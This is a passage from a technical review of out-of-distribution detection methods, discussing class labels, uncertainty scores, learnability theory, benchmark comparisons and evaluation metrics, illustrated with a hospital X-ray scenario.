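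They also prove upper bounds on the errors of an ideal version of the filter. If a share ω of a very large batch is OOD, the bound is ω/(1 − ω) for the share of familiar images wrongly removed and at least (1 − ω)/(2ω) for the share of outliers missed. In the main experiments ω is 0.5, so the first bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. If 10% of the batch is OOD, the second bound is at least 450%, which also guarantees nothing. Both bounds can be informative only if between a third and a half of the batch is OOD, which would be very unusual for a week of hospital images.

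## When class labels help and what they leave out

Țifrea and colleagues' comparison couldn't show what labels contribute, because their label-based method also differed from nnPU in other ways. In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) tested the effect of labels more cleanly by training the same kind of network on the same images with and without class labels. They also developed a theory of when the labels should matter.

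### Labels as links between images

The theory treats the training set as a graph. Its nodes are the training images and altered copies of them, such as crops or blurred versions. Let T(x|x̄) be the probability that altering the original image x̄ produces x. Without labels, the link between two nodes is strong if they are likely to be copies of the same original:

$$w_u(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\bigl[T(x\mid\bar x)\,T(x'\mid\bar x)\bigr].$$

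Labels add links between nodes of the same class. If q_c(x) is the average of T(x|x̄) over the originals in class c, the new link is

$$w_l(x,x')=\phi_u\,w_u(x,x')+\phi_l\sum_c q_c(x)\,q_c(x'),$$

where φ_u and φ_l set the weight of each part. The links form a matrix, and its leading eigenvectors serve as the features. Each eigenvector gives every node a number, and the leading ones give similar numbers to nodes with strong links.

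Suppose there are two X-rays of influenza and two of tuberculosis. Each has a link of 1 to itself and 0.2 to each of the others. The leading eigenvector gives all four the same number, so it can't tell them apart. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates the two diseases, and (1, −1, 0, 0) separates the two influenza patients. Both have an eigenvalue of 0.8, so neither is favoured. If labels add 0.5 to every link within a disease, including each image's link to itself, the first pattern's eigenvalue rises to 1.8 and the second's stays at 0.8. The second feature then separates the diseases.

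Du and colleagues show that a neural network can learn these features with a contrastive loss. The graph contains no OOD images, so they compute an OOD image's features afterwards from its links to the ID images.

### What the bound promises

Du and colleagues judge the features with a linear probe, the best linear classifier for telling ID features from OOD features. Because the probe trains on OOD images, it measures whether the features could separate the two groups. A detector trained without outliers can't be expected to separate them as well.

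Their bound puts a minimum on how much labels reduce the probe's error. The minimum is largest under three conditions:

- The OOD images have strong links to the ID images, as near OOD images do.
- The ID images have only sparse links to each other without labels.
- The ID images have strong links to labelled images from the different classes.

In a simulation with three classes of 40 points each, using class labels reduced the probe's error on near OOD points from 0.09 to zero. Its error on far OOD points was zero with or without labels.

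The simplified bound is always positive, but this doesn't prove that labels never hurt. The bound compares upper limits on the probe's error rather than the errors themselves, and the proof considers only small increases in the label weight φ_l from zero. The proof also assumes that the leading eigenvectors found without labels can already express the pattern of links to each class. This excludes cases where unlabelled training misses the classes, where labels would probably matter most.

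### Gains on CIFAR-100

The real test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 was the near OOD set, and house numbers, textures and three sets of scenes were the far ones. Du and colleagues measured detection in three ways, and the table shows how much labels raised the AUROC in each:

| Detector applied to the features | Near OOD | Far OOD, average |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on images from the test's OOD set | 0.031 | under 0.001 |
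| Probe trained on other outliers | 0.123 | 0.061 |
| Nearest neighbours, no outliers | 0.157 | 0.124 |

The middle row shows the main result, an AUROC gain of 12.3 points on near OOD images and 6.06 points on far ones. Even with this gain, the AUROC on near OOD images was only 0.677, and the detector still accepted 91% of them at the usual threshold.

Labels helped more on near OOD images than on far ones in every row, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small in the last row, which is closest to how a hospital would use a detector. The effect of labels also varied a lot among the far OOD sets. With nearest neighbours, labels raised the AUROC by 0.280 on one set of scenes but lowered it from 0.939 to 0.863 on house numbers, where the share of images accepted rose from 27% to 55%. Because the experiment had only one near OOD set and the far ones varied so much, it is stronger evidence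 that labels usually help than that closeness determines how much they help.

### When training without labels must fail

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, make a stronger case for labels. They suppose that an input consists of two independent parts, and that a network trained without labels needs only the first part for its training task. If the network keeps no more information than the task requires, its features contain no information about the second part. If the classes depend only on the second part, no detector using these features can distinguish known classes from new ones, a failure they call label blindness.

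One example is a contrastive network trained on photographs of faces. The network can recognise that two altered copies come from the same photograph without using the person's expression, and its features depended little on the eyebrows and mouth. It failed to detect new expressions.

Standard benchmarks can hide this problem, because a detector can separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers without any information about the classes. Yang and colleagues therefore propose "adjacent" tests, in which randomly chosen classes of one dataset are known and the others are OOD. Țifrea and colleagues' tests on half of the classes were of this kind.

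The theorem describes an ideal network that discards all superfluous information. Real networks keep some of it, which is presumably why contrastive features learned without labels do reasonably well on many benchmarks. For partial dependence, Yang and colleagues have only a weaker result, that the minimum error in predicting the labels from the features rises as the two share less information.

### The same argument applied to labels

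A classifier can miss features that its labels don't depend on. For example, if a hospital's archive contains only X-rays, features that distinguish X-rays from other pictures don't help a classifier trained on it to tell influenza from tuberculosis. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) points out that the usual classification loss then doesn't reward the network for preserving those features. Training may therefore remove the features that would show that an image isn't an X-ray.

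*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves an idealised version of this for training data from a single domain, such as medical images, and reports that a detector accepted 53% of handwritten digits, which a person would reject at a glance. According to both works, the problem is less severe when the classes come from varied settings, as in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If so, results on those datasets overstate how well classifier-based detectors would work in a hospital.

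Li and colleagues give a near OOD example in which the training classes don't come from a single domain. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 0.537. The network didn't have to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat during training, because fur alone would be enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck.

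Li and colleagues' charge that feature-based methods answer the wrong question rests on failures like this one.

### Missing features and irrelevant ones

Li and colleagues used much the same method as Du and colleagues to find out how much a better score could achieve. They trained a linear probe on both ID and OOD features from four ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets and two vision transformers). The test sets included ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand. Even this probe could not fully separate ID from OOD images on the harder sets. They call the remaining error irreducible because the features of some ID and OOD images are indistinguishable.

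"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the probe draws only flat boundaries. Nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis method draw curved ones, which might separate groups that a flat boundary can't. The probe gives a good estimate of what the features contain, but another detector could still do better.

A second part of the error comes from features that don't help separate the two groups but still affect the distance. Li and colleagues estimated its size by using the OOD images to choose features for the Mahalanobis method. They found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the probe.

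The best directions depended on the outliers. With one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it much worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel uninformative directions using ID data alone, brought little or no improvement on the transformers. This supports Li and colleagues' view that it's impossible to tell from the training data which features will matter.

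### How the two accounts fit together

Du and colleagues' results allow the same split, since they tested both a probe and nearest neighbours on features learned with and without labels. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC that each detector fell short of 1 breaks down as follows:

| Part | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lost because even the probe can't separate the groups | 0.141 | 0.110 |
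| Lost because nearest neighbours does worse than the probe | 0.274 | 0.147 |
| AUROC of nearest neighbours | 0.586 | 0.743 |

Labels reduced both losses, but most of the improvement came from reducing the second. On this pair, they helped more by giving useful information greater weight in the distance than by adding missing information.

Labels had the opposite effect on house numbers, where nearest neighbours did worse with them. The probe's AUROC was above 0.999 with and without labels, so labels did not remove the information needed to recognise house numbers. The most likely explanation is that labels gave more weight to differences between objects and less to whatever makes a house number look unusual.

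The two papers are therefore compatible. Labels can improve the features used to detect most outliers, but those features may still omit or give too little weight to the information needed to detect a particular one. In the hospital, labels would help to detect a new pneumonia whose shadows differ from those of the known conditions in the same ways that those conditions differ from one another. They would do little to help detect one that resembles influenza in all those ways and differs only in a detail that no diagnosis has depended on.

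### Doubt about the label is not doubt about the source

Uncertainty scores depend on the classifier's features too, so they fail when ID and OOD features overlap. Li and colleagues describe two further kinds of failure.

A good classifier should be unsure how to label some familiar images, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects, each with its own class. When Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores separated only these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

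Classifiers can also be confident on unfamiliar images. ImageNet classifiers were about as confident on close-ups of "striped" textures as on familiar images, so all the uncertainty scores performed close to chance. Li and colleagues singled out this texture class, but the problem is general. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and three other scores based on the logits averaged more than 60%.

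They found similar failures in language. BART, a 2019 language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted as in-distribution about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions and between 83% and 88% of pairs adapted from Wikipedia questions. The caption pairs pose the same task with the same three labels, so accepting them is an error only if the user wants to detect covariate shift.

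A score can still be useful if it doesn't directly measure whether an input is out of distribution, since every detector trained without outliers relies on a surrogate objective. Its usefulness depends on how often it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones correctly, and a detector that accepts two thirds of unfamiliar images is wrong too often for a hospital to rely on it.

### Whether epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data

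Li and colleagues argue that a detector wouldn't measure unfamiliarity even if it separated ignorance from ambiguity in these scores and used only the ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. In their thought experiment, the amount of ID data grows without limit, so the plausible models converge on one and epistemic uncertainty falls to zero, even though unfamiliar images still exist.

The argument is right about the limit, but a detector only has to rank images, and uncertainty can shrink everywhere without changing their order. Consider a linear model with two input features, where the prior variance of each weight and the variance of the noise are both 1. After training on inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the variance of its prediction due to uncertainty about the weights is

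$$v(x)=x^{\top}\Bigl(I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i x_i^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}x.$$

Suppose the first feature is always 1 in training, and the second is either always 0 or split evenly between 0.1 and −0.1. An unfamiliar input has 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second.

| Second feature in training | Training inputs | Uncertainty, familiar input | Uncertainty, unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 100 | 0.0099 | 1 |
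| Always 0 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.1 or −0.1 | 100 | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 or −0.1 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |

If the second feature never varies in training, the data don't constrain its weight, and the uncertainty about the unfamiliar input stays at 1 no matter how much data is added. If the feature varies slightly, that uncertainty shrinks but remains about 50 times the uncertainty about a familiar input. The ranking is correct in every row. In practice, though, an ensemble of ten networks measures such small values only roughly, so its errors could hide the difference between the two inputs.

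Non-parametric models are another exception. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point to the Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel, in which training data reduce uncertainty only nearby. If all the training inputs are at one point, the variance at a new input three kernel widths away stays above 99.98% of its value before training, however many training inputs there are.

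Bayesian reasoning alone does not guarantee that a neural network will be uncertain far from its training data. A Bayesian network with infinitely wide layers becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function. D'Angelo and Henning computed exact predictions for such networks and found that with common activation functions, including ReLU, uncertainty did not follow the density of the data. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly. In their thought experiment, only two models are possible, and the two differ everywhere. A little data is then enough to rule one out, and uncertainty vanishes everywhere, including far from the data.

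They also suspect a trade-off between generalisation and detection, because prior knowledge that lets a network generalise beyond its training data also makes its predictions there more certain, and a detector relies on those predictions being uncertain.

Li and colleagues tested their argument on a network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained only a final linear layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the posterior distribution of that layer's weights with a Gaussian. As training data increased, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

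This is weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty in general. The plotted confidence is the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction, which includes ambiguity. The frozen features are also a problem, as Toure and Stephens (2026) show in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. They gave some CIFAR-10 training images random labels, which should raise ambiguity but hardly affect epistemic uncertainty. In a fully Bayesian network, mutual information changed by at most 0.04% for every 1% change in ambiguity. With a frozen network and a Bayesian final layer, it changed by 0.7% to 1.8%.

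Epistemic uncertainty can still be useful with realistic amounts of data. Toure and Stephens trained a Bayesian network on the records of about 40,000 intensive-care patients to predict who would die, and used newborns as the OOD group. Mutual information detected the newborns with an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.688 for softmax confidence. They warn that this doesn't prove such scores detect outliers reliably. Hofman and colleagues found that even with ImageNet's more than one million training images, ensembles clearly beat a single classifier on far OOD images.

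The results support a more modest version of Li and colleagues' argument, that whether uncertainty rises on an unfamiliar image depends on the model's assumptions as much as on the image. The claim that more data makes epistemic uncertainty useless is too strong.

### More classes and larger pretraining

When a classifier lacks features because its labels never required them, training it on more classes may help. A network that also had to distinguish cats from foxes would need to learn more than that both have fur, and some of what it learned might also set dogs apart. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps. But more classes don't guarantee the right features, as the failures of ImageNet classifiers with a thousand classes show.

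Li and colleagues tested 54 pretrained networks. Among those below about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks were also better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images by softmax confidence. Above that level, the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k detected these images much better than other networks with nearly the same accuracy. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, so those networks had already been trained on the classes that were meant to be unfamiliar.

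DINOv2 avoids this particular overlap in labels because it learns from a very large collection of images without using labels. With its largest version, ViT-G/14, softmax confidence accepted 56.2% of ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The linear probe still had more than 5% error, measured as 1 minus AUROC. The best of six practical detectors did worse than the probe, and using the outliers to choose features recovered much of the difference. Scale therefore reduced both kinds of error, but reduced the error from missing features very slowly.

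Some of the best features in the comparison came from pretraining without labels, so enough varied images can partly replace labels. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem, because a hard enough task on varied images may require the features that the labels depend on.

When the training data is narrow, pretrained features can be used to filter out images from another domain. *Domain Feature Collapse* reports that this filtering resolves the failure on digits. A hospital could use it to reject a photograph or an X-ray of a foot. It can't catch a new pneumonia, which comes from the same domain as the known conditions. Țifrea and colleagues' pretrained vision transformer did little better than chance on new lung conditions, which suggests that general-purpose features don't solve that problem either.

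### Combined scores and credal sets

Another response is to combine the two kinds of score, since one may catch what the other misses. Li and colleagues added a rescaled Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence. For some networks, the sum did better on textures than either score alone, so the two scores' errors differ to some extent. The sum had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on photographs of plants and animals. ViM, an established method that combines features and logits, was no more consistent. The logits are computed from the same features, so a combination can't recover information that those features lack.

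Löhr and colleagues (October 2026) respond directly to Li and colleagues. They accept that uncertainty about labels differs from uncertainty about where an input came from, and they do not claim to have solved the problem. They argue that their credal sets are less exposed to it because the size of a set depends on how many training images have similar features, rather than on whether several networks disagree.

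With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, their method had a higher AUROC than six other ways of building credal sets:

| Unfamiliar images | Löhr and colleagues | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.929 | 0.912 |
| House numbers | 0.980 | 0.972 |
| Scenes | 0.941 | 0.920 |

The method also needs only one network, while most competing methods train several. Its sets grew substantially as blood cell images became more corrupted, while those of the other methods barely grew.

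The gains are modest but consistent, and they come from comparing the input with the training data, which uncertainty scores usually don't do. This comparison addresses the criticism of uncertainty methods, but it also makes the method feature-based, so the criticism of feature-based methods applies to it. If a network gives dogs the same features as cats, an image of a dog will have features similar to those of thousands of training images and get a small credal set. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the quality of the features and say its sensitivity to them needs closer study.

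## Whether one objective is best for every kind of unfamiliar input

Löhr and colleagues' credal sets work only if unfamiliar images have unusual features, and every other detector so far has depended on a similar condition. Learning theorists have proved that a hospital, for example, cannot build a detector that catches every possible new disease, however many X-rays of known diseases it is trained on.

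### What it means for detection to be learnable

In ordinary classification, a suitable learner with enough training data gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error rate its classifiers can reach, whatever the distribution of the data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (NeurIPS 2022) applied this idea to OOD detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory from error rates to AUROC.

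Let ω be the share of incoming inputs that are OOD. If R_in(h) is a detector's error on ID inputs and R_out(h) is the share of OOD inputs it accepts, its overall risk is

$$R_\omega(h)=(1-\omega)\,R_{\text{in}}(h)+\omega\,R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

A learner A gets n training examples S, all of them ID, and returns a detector A(S). Detection is learnable for a collection of possible ID and OOD distributions if a single learner satisfies

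$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[R_\omega(A(S))-\inf_h R_\omega(h)\Bigr]\le\varepsilon(n)$$

for every pair of distributions in the collection and every ω, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

The training data don't depend on the OOD distribution. Suppose some X-rays could show either a known condition or the new disease. Accepting everything avoids all errors on known conditions, and rejecting everything avoids all errors on the new disease, but no detector can do both. The best compromise depends on ω, which is unknown during training. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is therefore not learnable if any pair of distributions is possible.

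AUROC doesn't depend on ω, but it has a similar problem. Suppose familiar X-rays come in two equally common kinds, A and B, and the new disease looks either always like A or always like B. A detector that ranks B as more familiar than A has an AUROC of 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The opposite ranking reverses the two values. The best possible AUROC is 0.75 in both cases, but familiar data alone can't determine which ranking achieves it, however much is available.

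Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. For large enough fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, although there are about 10^7398 different colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. A learner can succeed on a finite set by accepting only exact copies of its training images, but this would take far too many images to be practical.

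### A no-free-lunch example with three X-rays

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a no-free-lunch theorem in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showing that no learner does well in every possible situation. The smallest case of their argument has three X-rays, two that are familiar and equally common and one that shows the new disease. The learner sees one familiar X-ray and must decide what to do with the other two, either of which could show the new disease.

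| Decision on the two unseen X-rays | Familiar inputs rejected | New cases accepted | Risk if half of the inputs are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Reject both | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Accept one at random | 25% on average | 50% on average | 37.5% |

Every rule has an average risk of at least the smaller of ω and (1 − ω)/2, so its risk is at least that high in some arrangement.

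A larger training set doesn't remove the problem, because the same argument works with 3N X-rays, of which 2N are familiar and N are new. A learner that draws N training examples sees at most half of the familiar X-rays and can't tell which of the unseen X-rays are familiar, so the minimum risk stays the same however large N is.

In this argument, any subset of the X-rays could be the familiar ones, so an X-ray almost identical to a training image is no more likely to be familiar than any other. Real detectors rely on the assumption that X-rays similar to the training images are more likely to be familiar, and the theorem shows that this assumption is necessary.

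### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker goal, in which the number of training examples the learner needs may depend on the distribution it faces. Even then, it isn't enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, since any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs of distributions. Adding any one of the following assumptions makes detection learnable in this weaker sense:

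| Added assumption | Detector that then works | Methods that rely on something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from all ID inputs | Accept anything within τ of a training input | Nearest neighbours and other feature distances |
| The ID density changes gradually | Estimate the density and accept where it is high enough | Density estimation |
| The OOD density changes gradually | Accept anything very close to a training input | Tight boundaries around the data |
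| The ID region is convex and has an ordinary density | Accept anything in the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the training inputs | One-class methods that use a single simple region |

A gradually changing ID density helps because it keeps high-density points away from OOD inputs. The ID density is zero at every OOD input, so if its slope is at most C, a point with density t must be at least t/C away from the nearest OOD input. A gradually changing OOD density can't have sharp peaks, so small regions around the training inputs contain few OOD inputs. Assuming that the OOD density changes gradually is similar to Bishop's assumption that OOD inputs are spread evenly, but much weaker.

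In the first three cases, but not the convex case, a limit on the size of the ID region also makes a fixed number of examples sufficient for every distribution. Convexity is also the assumption that varied classes most obviously violate, because the convex hull of two separate clusters includes everything between them.

None of these four assumptions involves class labels, but training on labels can help make the first one true of a network's features. The guarantee no longer holds when known and new classes share the same features, as cats and dogs did in Li and colleagues' test.

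The theory is less informative about predictive uncertainty. Fang and colleagues present their results as support for softmax confidence, temperature scaling and energy scores. They prove that, under restrictive conditions, some learner can succeed if it uses one of these scores and a large enough network. They don't prove that ordinary classifier training is such a learner, so the result doesn't explain why a classifier should be unsure about a new disease.

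One of their sufficient conditions resembles training against noise. It requires an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs to have a density between fixed positive limits over the whole input space. If ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, OOD inputs must then occur everywhere that ID inputs don't, which for X-rays mostly means images of static.

An unlabelled batch of inputs can replace some of these assumptions with evidence about the OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this as a direction for further theory, and Blanchard and colleagues' results already show what it can achieve. Garov and Chaudhuri also point out that their theorems concern the worst case, while no opponent chooses a hospital's X-rays. Large comparisons of detectors can show how much the choice of method matters outside the worst case.

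### Twenty-one detectors on 56 versions of one network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. The eight OOD sets ranged from classes that closely resemble ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

Averaged over detectors and test sets, AUROC first rose with the network's accuracy and then fell slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, 76.2%, and −0.082 above it. The rise may have more to do with training method than accuracy, because most of the less accurate networks had trained on adversarial examples. The fall is small, but it contradicts the common belief that improving a classifier automatically improves detection. Li and colleagues saw a similar change at about 75% accuracy in networks of many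 designs.

Krumpl and colleagues link the fall to training methods such as MixUp, which trains a model on blends of two images. These methods compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

Detection by softmax confidence improved steeply as accuracy rose to the original network's level, while detection by nearest neighbours improved only modestly. Beyond that level, SCALE and ReAct, which alter a network's activations before scoring an image, got markedly worse. The Gram matrix method and GEN, a score computed from the classifier's outputs, hardly changed. Detectors that share an objective therefore didn't always behave alike, although methods based on the geometry of the features were comparatively stable overall.

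All 21 detectors start from a trained classifier, so the comparison doesn't test density models of raw images, one-class detectors or PU learning.

### Matching the score to the features

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) varied the network design and the number of classes as well as the training. They trained on four image sets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance in the features of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. They graded each score by how well it separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones, which is a broader task than OOD detection alone.

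Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding misclassified familiar images. On near OOD images, the best scores for convolutional networks measured the margin between classes. As the images became less familiar, scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive. For fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the best scores measured how poorly an image's features fit the main directions of variation in the training features.

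Part of this pattern was predictable. In many well-trained classifiers, the features of each class gather around a single point, a tendency called neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of this tendency on the training data to predict a shortlist of suitable scores. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional design, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. The shortlist's gap to the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than that of the strongest single score used everywhere.

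That comparison favors the shortlist because it counts only the shortlist's best member, even though a user would still have to pick one. The result also doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. The predictor needs no OOD images for the new network, but it learned from how other networks performed on OOD images, so it works only if future outliers resemble those images.

### Forty methods and the colour of ink

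In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 40 methods with a wider range of objectives, including a normalizing flow, Deep SVDD, deep ensembles and outlier exposure. They trained classifiers on medical and industrial images and tested whether the methods detected foreign marks, such as ink on a photograph of a skin lesion.

Most methods detected a mark better if its colour resembled that of the part of the image the classifier uses. For skin lesions, which are reddish, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

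Red and black marks might also differ in other ways, such as which clinic made them. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the colour charts in some of the photographs, changing reddish ones to black and others to the average colour of a lesion, while keeping their texture.

In these tests, the mark that looked more like a lesion was easier to detect, contrary to the usual idea that detection gets harder as outliers become more like the training data.

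Methods that use features from inside the network lost more performance than those that use its outputs or last hidden layer. Anthony and colleagues found that a mark's colour mainly changed the features in directions where the training features already varied a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to changes in those directions. Removing those directions reduced the effect for several methods. Ren and colleagues found the reverse with CIFAR-100, where the directions with the most variance were the useful ones.

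The normalizing flow also did significantly worse on marks of dissimilar colours, so the problem isn't limited to detectors built on a classifier. But one flow isn't enough evidence to draw conclusions about density models in general.

The three studies support a rough comparison between two of the objectives:

| Study | Uncertainty, from the classifier's outputs | Models of the inputs, from its features |
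|---|---|---|
| Krumpl and colleagues | More sensitive to how the network trained, with exceptions such as GEN | Comparatively stable |
| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | Better for misclassified images, and for near OOD images on convolutional networks | Better for farther OOD images and on vision transformers |
| Anthony and colleagues | Smaller losses when a mark's colour is dissimilar | Larger losses |

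Neither objective is better in every case, although the division into output-based and feature-based methods is approximate because several methods combine the two. Feature-based methods performed better when the training method changed and worse when the colour of the outliers changed. A hospital could check the training method before using a detector, but not the colour of the outliers it would encounter.

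### How the design of a benchmark affects the ranking

Fang and colleagues observe that in far OOD benchmarks, such as CIFAR-10 against handwritten digits, the datasets differ in style as well as class. They model this case as distributions a fixed distance apart and show that detection is then learnable. A good result on such a test is weak evidence that a method would detect a new pneumonia, because those X-rays come from the same scanners as the others. Recolouring, as Anthony and colleagues did, or holding out classes from one dataset changes fewer things at once.

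Tuning is another problem. Krumpl and colleagues tuned every detector that has adjustable settings on a held-out set that included OOD images, which gave those detectors information a hospital wouldn't have. Anthony and colleagues' 40 methods had 3,795 configurations in total, about 95 per method, and the best network layer for detecting one kind of mark can be the worst for another.

Thresholds can also depend on the test outliers. When a benchmark counts OOD inputs as positive, the threshold behind FPR@95 changes from one test set to the next. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that a real system needs one threshold for everything. They illustrated this with ODIN and SNGP on CIFAR-10, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that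 each detector accepted:

| Detector | Tiny ImageNet | Scenes | House numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% | 22.2% |
| SNGP | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

The average favours SNGP, but on Tiny ImageNet it missed more than three times as many images as ODIN. Adding another set of digits to the benchmark would probably make SNGP look even better, and replacing the house numbers with more everyday photographs might put ODIN ahead. Averages over near and far OOD sets have the same weakness, because the number of sets of each kind is the benchmark designer's choice. (The two detectors also used different networks, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did not intend the example as a contest.)

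They propose a new measure that averages both kinds of error over all thresholds, so detectors do better on it when they leave a wide gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. By this measure SNGP beats ODIN even on Tiny ImageNet, where its AUROC is lower (0.974 against 0.991). A wide gap makes it easier to choose a threshold. But stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order changes the measure, so two detectors that are equivalent in Bitterwolf and colleagues' sense can get different results.

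### What counts as in-distribution for a language model

All these tests assume that someone knows what the training data contained, which is often not the case for large language models. Developers mostly don't disclose the vast amounts of text they train these models on, so an outsider can't check whether a question is unlike all of it. Even with full disclosure, the answer could depend on which stage of training is considered. A question about tax law may be ordinary for the original training text but foreign to a chatbot that a hospital has fine-tuned on patients' enquiries. Large image models raise a similar difficulty. Anthony and colleagues left out models such as CLIP because those models had probably trained on the test images or similar ones. With language models, it can be easier to test for a more specific problem, such as missing information. In *Specification-Aware Predictive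 Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) divide a model's uncertainty about an answer into a part that a clearer question would remove, epistemic uncertainty, and a remainder. When they deleted key information from passages and asked small Gemma models about them, the first part detected the deletions with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for epistemic uncertainty. But missing information is a different problem from unfamiliarity. In their tests of wrong answers, the "in-distribution" questions were those with an intact passage or a single interpretation, whether or not the models had trained on anything similar.
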